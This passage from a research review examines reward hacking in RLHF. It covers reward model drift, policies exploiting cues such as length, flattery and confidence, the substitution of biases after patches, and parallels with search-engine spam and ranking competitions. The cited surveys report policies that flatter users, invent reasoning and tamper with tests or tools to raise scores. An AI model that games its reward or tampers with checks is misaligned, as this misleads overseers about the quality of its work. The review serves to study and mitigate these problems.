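The next reward model is trained on answers the policy generates, so the policy has some influence over how its later answers are scored. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ordinary training ignores this influence and that this can be harmful. The policy is trained to maximize the current reward, so it produces many answers that the reward model overrates. In their theory, retraining on those answers can strengthen the errors that the policy exploited.

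Their small-scale tests suggest that this is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. As a remedy, they penalize the policy for answers that would push the next reward model toward overrating it. In a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this penalty produced better answers than ordinary iterated RLHF.

Gauthier and colleagues' theory shows that retraining isn't guaranteed to help, but Wolf and colleagues found that the gap shrank even with small reward models. The results may differ because Gauthier and colleagues assume each reward model learns only from the current policy's answers, while the most successful method in Wolf and colleagues' experiment kept all the earlier comparisons.

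The gold-model experiments can't show how well retraining works when the labels are wrong, because they treat the gold model's labels as the truth. Those labels also don't vary with fatigue or changing standards, and labeling any number of strange answers costs almost nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that a real rater may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and that their own setup leaves this out.

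### Monthly reward models at Meta

Developers still have reasons to maintain reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes them as attractive for open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answer. But developers seldom publish how often they replace their reward models.

One detailed account comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between September and December 2024, the team updated its main reward model at intervals of 25, 31 and 41 days, each time training on all the comparisons collected so far. The table shows how often each version agreed with annotators who had compared replies in finished conversations:

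| Newest training data | September comparisons | October comparisons | November comparisons | December comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on comparisons collected less than a month after its last update. For live chats, it fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is chance level. Each update brought accuracy on the new comparisons back up without reducing it much on the old ones.

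Part of this apparently very rapid decay in accuracy probably has another cause. If accuracy were falling steadily, the September model should have done worse in December than in October, and it didn't. A reward model may also do well on a batch because it trained on those comparisons. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues split their data into training and test sets, and their reward models agreed with a single randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time. By that standard, 57% on new comparisons isn't much of a loss. The product was also changing, with new features such as image generation, so even a real loss of accuracy wouldn't all be due to optimization.

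The twelfth version of the chat model gives clearer evidence of overoptimization. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta tried it on real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the eleventh version had raised it by 18.2%. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% per version and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement isn't the same as quality, but the failure shows that even a recently updated reward model can give misleading scores if the policy has changed too much.

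### Converting months into distance

Statistical email filters trained on whole mailboxes were still accurate after seven to ten months. The comparable figure for a reward model depends on how quickly the policy trained against it changes. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If such a run reaches 200 nats after eight hours, it will have reached about 50 nats after four.

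The four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, or less than nine hours each, including the time to collect labels and train the reward model. The first reward model went from useful to worse than useless within a working day. More processors could have made this happen sooner, while a stronger KL penalty would have slowed the policy's change and eventually stopped it. Months of email don't correspond to a fixed number of nats of training, because the developer controls how fast the policy changes.

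A reward model can lose accuracy this quickly partly because all of the policy's answers change together. Spam comes from many senders, and some keep using old tricks that an old filter can still catch, but policy training uses the score of every answer to adjust the one model that writes them all. If the reward model stays fixed until the end of the run, it also isn't corrected by user reports during training.

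Retraining helps both spam filters and reward models because it adds labeled examples of the kinds of text they currently get wrong. Filters were retrained on spam padded with words common in legitimate email, and reward models on answers from a policy that had exploited an earlier reward model.

Because a developer can pause training until new labels arrive, the work of keeping the reward model accurate depends on the number of labeling rounds. Suppose a reward model is reliable until the policy has moved a distance of 5, and the developer wants to move it 20. That takes about four rounds of new comparisons, whether they are spread over two days or four months. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that the fourth round will improve the policy less than the first, and that the developer may have to go back to the original model if an earlier round went too far.

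## Whether removing one exploited cue shifts the pressure to another

Retraining on fresh comparisons can correct many of a reward model's errors at once. Developers also patch single cues, for example by subtracting points for length. The first view predicts that training will then just favor another cue, since the patched one no longer raises the reward. Spam is a rough precedent, since some tricks disappeared while others persisted, although filters weren't always the cause. With a language model, researchers can add a penalty and measure what else changes.

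A policy that loses one cue has many others to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts exploits by their target. The most common target is surface features such as length, flattery, politeness and formatting. Policies also invent reasoning to go with a correct final answer, exploit the blind spots of a particular judge, and tamper with the tests or tools that measure their work. According to the survey, a single score has to stand for truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different answers can earn the same reward. This explains why removing one cue leaves others available, but it doesn't predict whether policies will exploit those more.

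### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Researchers have studied length more than any other cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a language model simply picked the longer of two answers. Its picks matched people's choices about 57% of the time in two large collections of comparisons, so raters prefer longer answers only slightly.

Training can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong tendency to write them. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 57% preference corresponds to a reward lead of 0.28. If the reward model learns that lead and β is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer kind of answer by e^2.8, or about 17. A model that used to write the longer kind half the time will then write it 94% of the time.

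In 2023, Singhal and colleagues attributed much of the measured gain from preference training to length. They tried to remove this cue by balancing the training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often than shorter ones. According to Lamparth and colleagues, balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length on one dataset from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it lost more than three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which would give 50%. On two other datasets, the policies trained with balanced data won 57% and 44% of comparisons with ordinary policies.

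Some of the preference for length is justified. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. If answers get worse after a length fix, the fix may have overcorrected by removing something useful, which can happen without any other cue taking over.

### A penalty that made answers shorter and less accurate

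Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training a Llama model with three billion parameters against a reward model with eight billion. In some runs they subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. At λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains four points. They trained four copies at each of three settings, for 600 steps each:

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
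|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers the model gave up when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

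The stronger penalty shortened the answers as intended, but on open trivia questions the model was wrong much more often and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have missed them. The model's tendency to give in to objections did not change significantly.

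Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones. Hedging also makes answers longer, so a length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop its hedges.

The accuracy loss is clearer than its cause. Stated confidence rose by four percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so the drop in accuracy accounts for most of the widening gap between them. The researchers didn't check whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these particular answers. Overcorrecting for length could also have contributed to the accuracy loss. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, but the strong penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The weaker penalty returned answers to roughly their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were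 at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Accuracy also varied among the four copies at λ = 8, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%. All the runs used one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

The reward model had other weaknesses to exploit. In a separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe, researchers edited answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's judgments. The reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate features that the stronger model rated negatively, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

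### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the question

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no test of this kind can show whether the correction ended the exploitation or shifted it to another cue, even if developers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

The effect of a correction depends on which features occur together in the policy's writing. Suppose one policy hedges mostly in its longer answers. A length penalty makes those answers rarer, so the policy sounds more confident even though nobody changed the reward for confidence. If another policy hedges equally in long and short answers, the same penalty doesn't change how confident it sounds. The corrected reward model and the fixed set of test answers are the same in both cases, so every test score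 is the same too.

In the simplified setting of the proof, removing a reward for length has these effects:

change in confidence = −ρ(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −ρ(length, quality) / β

Here ρ is the correlation between two features in the policy's answers before training. If a correlation is either 0 or 0.5 in size and β is 1, the same correction can have four outcomes:

| The policy's longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
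|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Cure |
| Worse, and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| Better, and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

A developer can find out which of these has happened by training one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then comparing what they write. The comparison shows directly whether quality improved and whether other cues changed. It requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and it can miss any cue nobody thought to measure.

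The proof has one exception. If the fixed answers come from the policy about to be trained, the developer can estimate the effects of training by giving more weight to the answers that training will favor. The estimate is unreliable if training favors answers that the policy seldom wrote before. Fixed tests are also somewhat informative in practice. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the accuracy of ten reward models on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.61 with how well policies did after training against those models.

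A published length correction shows how a fixed test can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, which then chose among 64 answers to each prompt. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Four of the five models now favored shorter answers, up from one. The effect on quality was small and mixed, with answers chosen using the correction winning between 48% and 51% of comparisons against those chosen without it.

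### Biases that yield to a simple correction, and two that don't

Some biases are easier to remove than others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, a study led by the same two researchers, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. Their correction works inside the network:

1. They give the reward model pairs of answers that differ mainly in one cue, such as a short and a long solution to the same problem.
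2. They average the difference in the network's internal activity between the two kinds of answer. This gives a direction that represents the cue.
3. They subtract the part of the activity that lies along that direction before the network computes the reward.

To test for length bias, researchers compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of correct ones. The oldest reward model favored the long versions. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to avoid this bias, penalized length and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. The correction reduced both the bias toward length and the bias against it.

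The correction also reduced the penalty for hedging. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Afterward, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. A similar correction reduced a preference for answers in certain positions in a list, though not in every model.

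Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could judge correctly, then added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored answers that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The correction couldn't reduce this without also making the models less likely to favor agreement when the user was right, or causing some other loss. This makes sense because agreement is often correct. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a good answer agrees, so the network can't ignore agreement the way it can ignore extra words.

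The reward models also favored or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. These correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Fein and colleagues say that this bias, like the agreement bias, needs a more fundamental solution. If developers remove only the easy biases, a policy can still exploit these two.

### The spread of "rather than"

A study of scientific writing suggests how a cue that nobody planned to reward might spread. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. Two recent OpenAI models, asked to write papers from real titles and abstracts, used it 1.6 to 2.2 times per 1,000 words in their first drafts. Two of the researchers, who didn't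 know where each sentence came from, found about one use in ten from 2026 annoying and almost none from 2019.

Preference data may contribute to this. In two datasets with human raters, answers containing the phrase had 24% and 37% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for length. In two datasets with AI judges, the figures were 9% and about zero.

The researchers also had four reward models score 424 sentences in three versions: with their "rather than" clause, without it, and with an ordinary clause of the same length in its place. One reward model scored the original 1.54 points higher than the shortened sentence, but adding the ordinary clause raised the score by 0.91 points, so length accounted for well over half of the apparent preference for contrast. All four reward models still scored the original above the version of equal length in about 70% of cases, but that may be due to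 what the clause said and not to the contrast.

A rater who compares two short answers may reasonably like a rhetorical contrast in one of them. Readers get annoyed when they meet the same device eight times in a paper, which a rater can't notice from a single comparison. Collecting more such comparisons wouldn't fix this.

But the study doesn't show that preference training caused the increase. Zamaraeva and colleagues call that a conjecture, and their most direct test counts against it. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released versions from before and after preference training. For papers based on 2026 abstracts, the rate of "rather than" fell from 0.44 per 1,000 words before preference training to 0.22 after it. For those based on 2019 abstracts, it rose from 0.04 to 0.09. The counts were small, but they show no consistent rise, even though Tülu 3's preference data slightly favored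 the phrase.

One result resembles substitution. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol revised papers it had written from 2026 abstracts in response to a review, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while the related pattern "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. However, nobody had penalized "rather than", and the model seldom replaced one form with the other in the same sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 used both forms more often when it revised. To test for substitution, researchers would have to penalize "rather than" during training and count the alternatives.

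### Fixes with no measured cost

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of ways to reduce reward model biases. None reported enough to rule out that removing one bias led the policy to exploit another. In 5 studies, a fix made answers worse in at least one setting, though for 2 of these the only evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. In 12, the fix improved the outputs of the trained or selected policy, and the other 13 didn't isolate the effect of the fix on policy quality.

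That standard is strict. To count as a clean success, a fix has to improve quality without changing any other irrelevant cue, and even a decrease counts as a change. A length fix that also reduced flattery would fail. So the absence of a certified cure doesn't mean that the fixes failed, and several did well:

| Fix | Result compared with the uncorrected reward model |
|---|---|
| A second model absorbs the length bias during training, and developers then discard it | People preferred the new policy's answers 57% of the time, and they were shorter |
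| Mixed-up pairs of prompts and answers teach the reward model to ignore features unrelated to the prompt | The win rate, adjusted for length, rose from 33% to 52%, with shorter answers |
| The reward for length depends on whether the prompt calls for detail | An AI judge preferred the new policy in 37% of comparisons and the old one in 28%, with shorter answers |

The study in which the length reward depended on the prompt is one of the five with a failure because researchers also tested balanced training data, which made answers worse. All three results in the table come from policies after training, so they are better evidence than scores on fixed answers. Most are from single experiments, and none included a full check of other cues. In a fourth study, researchers measured one possible side effect and found that refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

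Fein and colleagues' corrections also did little harm to performance overall. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 70.1% after the correction for hedging and fell to 69.3% after all the corrections together. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, it improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models but worsened them for the fifth, which won 46% of comparisons with its uncorrected version. The researchers didn't measure whether the chosen answers had become more flattering or more confident.

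### A law or a risk

The usual training objective has no fixed amount of pressure that must shift to another cue when one is removed. If the rewards for different cues are additive and the cues vary independently in the policy's answers, removing the bonus for length does not change the odds of flattery.

The result is different if the developer trains until the policy has moved a fixed distance, because a policy that doesn't move toward longer answers can move further in other directions. Suppose the reward model gives equal weight to length, confidence and quality, and all three are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If the developer removes length from the reward and keeps the KL divergence the same, the increase in confidence is 22% larger (a factor of √(3/2)). But the increase in quality is also 22% larger, so some of the pressure shifts toward better answers,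 as the third view would predict.

Cues in real answers are seldom independent, and it's hard to predict whether penalizing one will increase or reduce another. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty could increase flattery. They also cite *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, in which a policy that learned to exploit either padding or flattery did more of both, so a penalty on padding might also reduce flattery.

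Substitution is therefore a risk whose size depends on the policy, the reward model and the strength of the penalty. The risk is probably greatest when the penalty applies equally to every prompt and the cue carries some useful information, as length does. The length-penalty experiment is good evidence that a patch can do serious harm that its developers would miss. The successful fixes are evidence against the stronger claim that patching a judge only moves the problem, since the answers improved overall even if some other cue increased unnoticed.

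## Whether the pages that win search rankings are worse pages

Website owners, like a language model in training, can raise their score with better content or with cues. If cues usually work better than content, pages near the top of the results should be worse than pages further down, and pages should get worse as their owners compete.

### Product reviews on three search engines

Product reviews are hard for a search engine to rank well because many reviewers earn a commission when a reader clicks an affiliate link and buys the product. A careless review that ranks first can therefore earn more than a careful one that nobody sees.

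In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues searched for the best product in 7,392 categories on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple search engine for research that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages.

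| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that are reviews | Spam among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| Whole collection | 2% | 7% | – |

Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between rank and the average number of links at that rank was −0.99, but this describes averages over thousands of pages. The average fell by only about 0.2 links with each step down the rankings. If individual pages vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 links, the correlation for individual pages is only about −0.14. Bevendorff and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about single pages.

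Part of the pattern is also harmless. Someone who searches for "best headphones" probably wants a review, and reviews were more common near the top of the results too. Reviews often contain affiliate links, so a search engine that interprets the query correctly will return more pages with them.

The signs of lower text quality are weaker. One is a low type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), which means that the text repeats more words. Pages nearer the top had slightly lower ratios, but the averages ranged only from about 0.41 to 0.43, and the relationship disappeared within the top five. Top pages were also longer, and longer texts repeat more words regardless of quality. They were easier to read too, which most readers would count as an advantage.

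None of these measures shows whether the recommended headphones were good. The researchers got more direct evidence by inspecting the most common sites themselves. They found spam sites with automatically generated product lists on all three commercial search engines. Two of the researchers classified the sites separately and agreed on 76% of them. Bevendorff and colleagues also cite a user study of medical websites, in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimized pages.

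The study is therefore strong evidence that top-ranked reviews were more commercial and more optimized, and that some outright spam ranked well. It is much weaker evidence that the typical top result was worse than the typical result below it.

### Updates that helped for a while

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study, and review spam sites often vanished soon after a change. To follow the most link-heavy pages, Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page. In Google's results, this figure fell sharply after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. The size of the first drop is uncertain because the researchers had collected results only once before it.

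Google's results improved somewhat over the whole year, with less affiliate spam at the end than at the beginning. From late August 2023, the average number of affiliate links fell by only 0.07 from each rank to the next, so top pages no longer stood out as much. Bing started with more spam, but its 95th percentile fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023.

Meanwhile, the type-token ratio fell on all the search engines, meaning the text became more repetitive. The engines may have reduced one cue while text quality continued to decline, which would resemble bias substitution. But the study can't show that the updates caused the repetition, and a year is a short time to establish a trend. Bevendorff and colleagues think search is most likely a constant struggle in which spam enters the results, leaves after an update and comes back.

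This supports the second view, that an updated judge can recover. It also shows a drawback of waiting between updates, since spam sites can make money in the meantime.

### Content farms and Google's Panda update

The best-known attempt to remove a whole class of cheaply made pages came in 2011, when content farms were mass-producing articles to match what people typed into Google. The largest, Demand Media, owned the how-to site eHow and gave freelancers tens of thousands of assignments a day. According to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011), the company published 2 million articles in a year and had revenues of $253 million. Some articles were useful, such as advice on wedding showers, but others were less so, such as instructions for putting on a Speedo.

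Google's Panda update, released in February 2011, affected almost 12% of searches. *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that eHow had escaped while rivals such as Mahalo lost ground. SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?* explains that eHow gained visitors because so many competitors had fallen. Another change that spring affected about 2% of US searches and reached more of the low-quality sites Google had missed.

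Demand Media said at the time that outside estimates greatly exaggerated eHow's losses, according to TheDomains' *Demand Media issues statement on Googles Panda its effect on eHow* (2011). But the company later disclosed a 20% fall in visits from search. eHow's US visitors fell 34%, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. HubPages, another site with more than a million articles, did worse, and Search Engine Land found that its search visibility was still 62% below its pre-Panda level two years after the update. HubPages had recovered for a while after moving its articles to new subdomains, but it lost most of that gain.

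So a better judge can do lasting damage to a cheap strategy, although Panda may not explain all of a decline that took more than two years. The update also created new demand for cheap text. Retailers with generic product descriptions had lost rank too, and Poynter (2011) described some ordering quickly written text just to regain it. This fits the cheapest-cue argument, since it is easier for a furniture shop to buy new product descriptions than to become a better shop.

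These figures measure visitors and visibility, so they show that Google stopped favoring the farms but not whether searchers found better answers instead.

### Pages written by language models

Language models make content farming even cheaper. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a paper on websites dominated by machine-generated text, cites a 2025 study of 900,000 pages by the SEO company Ahrefs, titled *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*. The 74% includes pages with only some AI text and doesn't measure how many people see them.

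Some of these pages reach readers through AI search tools, which write an answer and cite web pages as sources. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Of 6,258 websites, 28% had at least one cited page that Pangram labeled as AI-generated, but two thirds of those sites had only one. The 25 most-cited sites supplied 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, and the rest came from many less prominent sites. To find out whether AI-written pages rank better or worse than human-written ones of equal quality, researchers would also have to look at the pages that the search tools did not cite.

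A high Google ranking also no longer guarantees as much attention as it did. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) tested 11,500 queries and found that Google displayed an AI-written summary above the ordinary results for 51.5% of representative queries from real users. The summaries, the ordinary results and Google's chatbot Gemini relied on very different sources, with an average overlap below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no shared sources) to 1 (identical lists). For comparison, two lists of ten sources with three in common would score 0.18.

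The summaries also seem to favor different kinds of pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), user-generated content made up 20% of the sources for summaries about technology but 53% of the ordinary first-page results. A website owner who wants to reach searchers therefore has to satisfy at least two systems, one that ranks the ordinary results and one that picks sources for the summaries. A trick that works on only one is less valuable. The difference in sources doesn't show which system picks better pages.

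### Students competing for first place

Studies of real websites can't show what a page would have looked like if its owner hadn't cared about ranking. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 52 students competed for first place on 31 queries, such as "used car parts". Five or six students competed on each query for eight rounds, writing texts of up to 150 words. Between rounds they saw their rivals' texts and the ranking, but not the formula behind it. High ranks earned extra credit for the exam.

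The losers gradually made their texts more like the winners'. Raifer and colleagues proved that this is sensible if the score rises up to some ideal value of a feature and then falls. Suppose a text that uses the query words twice loses to one that uses them six times. The loser doesn't know the ideal number, but any number between two and six must score higher than two, while seven might score lower than two.

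The real formula was more complicated, but copying still worked. The researchers trained a program to predict which former loser would win next, based only on how each text had changed. It classified 87.8% of the texts correctly, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every text would lose.

The share of relevant texts fell during the competition, partly because students were competing and partly because the organizers chose a bad reward. In the first two rounds, students stayed close to a relevant example they were given. The organizers then changed the ranking to favor texts that differed from the example, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant information.

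Keyword stuffing, the unnatural repetition of query words, mostly declined until the fifth round, when the organizers increased the reward for ranking high, and then it rose. Even so, annotators didn't classify any of the texts as spam.

Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2020), in *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics*, looked for the same behavior on the real web. They took almost 10,000 pages that ranked well for 200 queries in a 2009 collection and found 2008 versions of about three quarters of them. Over time, the pages used more of the query words and covered a narrower range of content. Those that rose to first place had also become more like earlier winners.

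This agrees with the results of the student competitions, but the choice of pages could produce much of the pattern. The researchers selected pages whose 2009 versions matched the queries well, so earlier versions would probably match less well even if nobody had tried to improve their rank. Vasilisky and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the pages' owners were competing for these queries.

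### Copying a planted winner

If authors copy whatever wins, a mistake by the judge can spread. Goren and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, tested this with 100 students in five-round competitions. In some of them, the researchers always put a text of their own in first place, whatever its score. Each planted text had an unusual trait:

| Planted winner | Change in students' texts | Relevance to the query |
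|---|---|---|
| Very short, 30 words on average | Much shorter | Similar at the start and end |
| Relevant, but without the query words | Fewer query words, with some recovery at the end | Similar at the start and end |
| About only one part of the topic | Closer to that part | Fell substantially, then recovered a little |
| Off topic, but with the query words | Less relevant and somewhat shorter | Fell sharply |
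| None | More query words | Similar at the start and end |

The students knew that search engines usually reward query words, but they removed those words when a planted text without them kept winning. For the query "barbados", for example, the planted text called the island "Bimshire". Some students put query words back in the last rounds, probably because removing them hadn't helped. The researchers had fixed only first place, so the ordinary formula still ranked everyone else.

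When no planted text was present, competing for rank didn't make the texts less relevant, which counts against the idea that optimization always harms quality. Relevance fell most when the judge put an irrelevant text first. Relevance is only part of quality, though, since a 30-word text about Barbados can be relevant and still leave out most of what a reader wants to know.

Students copied irrelevant traits partly because they saw only one winner per round and had to guess why it had won. An RLHF policy gets far more feedback, so a trait that happens to occur in one winning answer should have little lasting effect unless the reward model consistently favors it.

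Copying can also make pages too similar. Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that ranking pages purely by their probability of being relevant can be a mistake once authors respond to the ranking, because they may crowd onto the same topics and leave others uncovered. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Search results diversification in competitive search* that rewarding variety can reduce copying. But Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* that under common ways of rewarding variety, the competition may never settle, and authors keep changing their pages to gain rank.

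### Language models as authors and rankers

More recent competitions let students use AI tools. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, had 84 students write texts for 30 topics over ten rounds, with AI tools allowed in some competitions and not in others. Students often gave the tools a rival's work to build on. Of 44 prompts that the researchers collected, 24 included a winning text from the previous round. Five people then judged the quality of each text:

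| Judgment | AI tools allowed | No AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five called the text valid | 89% | 85% |
| At least four of five called it valid | 71% | 61% |
| At least three of five called it keyword stuffed | 6% | 9% |

More than 97% of all texts were relevant, and students with AI tools copied earlier texts less closely. At least in short texts on easy topics, language models helped people compete for rank without lowering quality. However, the judges assessed whether a text looked like acceptable content and did not check its facts.

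The competitions also required each text to rank well for three versions of a query, which may have helped. The texts became longer and more varied over time, whereas in Raifer and colleagues' earlier competitions, which used only one query per text, the content had become narrower. Nachimovsky and Raiber suggest that students broadened their texts to cover all three queries. If so, judging a text in several ways can encourage better coverage, although it could also encourage padding.

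*RLRF* (2025) trains language models to write texts that a search ranker prefers. Each training example pairs a higher-ranked text with a lower-ranked one, and training makes the model more likely to write texts like the first. Training uses only the order of the texts, not their scores. This is a common way to train models on human preferences, so replacing the human rater with a ranker brings search even closer to RLHF.

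The ranker can be a language model too. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites earlier findings that such rankers favor text written by language models, and that AI authors copy winning pages as people do. In the paper's own experiments, AI authors were better at raising their rank when they used the same language model as the ranker. An author can apparently benefit from favoring the same kind of text as the ranker, which doesn't make the page more useful to the reader.

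Nachimovsky and colleagues also measured how often rankers put a relevant text first, on a scale where 100 is best. With queries written by people, rankers based on language models scored 92.8 on human texts, 91.3 on AI texts and 89.8 on a mixture. But rankers that only matched words also did worst on the mixture, so a preference for AI writing can't fully explain the lower score. The mixture also had more texts for each query, which may have made the task harder.

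### When optimization puts the better page first

Even tricks that add nothing to a page can improve a ranking. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, considered two websites of fixed quality that compete for the top place. The search engine gives each site the score

s = q + α · e + ε

where q is the site's quality, e is its spending of effort on SEO, α is how well SEO works, and ε is the search engine's random error. If a site gains v from being first, its expected payoff is

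v · P(its score is higher) − e²/2

A site that gains more from visitors will put more effort into SEO. The extra effort helps correct the search engine's errors if that site is also the better one, but adds to them if it is the worse one.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the better site leads by 1 in quality, α is 1, and each site's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. Solving the model for the effort each site will choose gives these chances:

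| Situation | Better site's gain from ranking first | Worse site's gain from ranking first | Chance that the better site ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SEO | – | – | 72% |
| Both gain equally | 2 | 2 | 72% |
| Better site gains more | 3 | 1 | 78% |
| Worse site gains more | 1 | 3 | 63% |

When both sites gain equally, their efforts cancel out and the ranking doesn't change. Berman and Katona also show that too much SEO can undo the benefit, and that SEO can favor the better site in every case if the search page also has advertisements. A good site that misses the top place can buy an advertisement, and many visitors will find it anyway if searching is easy. This makes the top place less valuable to a bad site.

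Tricks that raise a page's ranking don't always hurt searchers. In the 2010 holiday season, an SEO campaign took JCPenney, an American retailer, to the top of Google's results for words such as "dresses" and "bedding". Google later punished the company for breaking its rules, but searchers had still found a store that sold those products. Berman and Katona point out that search engines usually earn less when companies spend money on SEO instead of advertisements, so search engines' opposition to SEO doesn't prove that it harms searchers.

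Their condition may well fail for product reviews, since a spam site full of affiliate links could earn more from each visitor than a careful reviewer who includes only a few. The model also leaves out the best case, in which the site owner improves the page, and the worst, in which SEO takes time and money that would have gone into improving it. Both depend on how much time and money it takes to improve the page compared with gaming the rankings, as in the writer's choice between corrections and padding.

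A similar condition applies to language models, even though a single policy writes all the answers. If the policy usually sounds more confident when it is right, some extra reward for confidence can help a noisy reward model favor correct answers, at least until the policy learns to sound confident in every answer.

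## Whether training on raters' approval makes wrong answers more convincing

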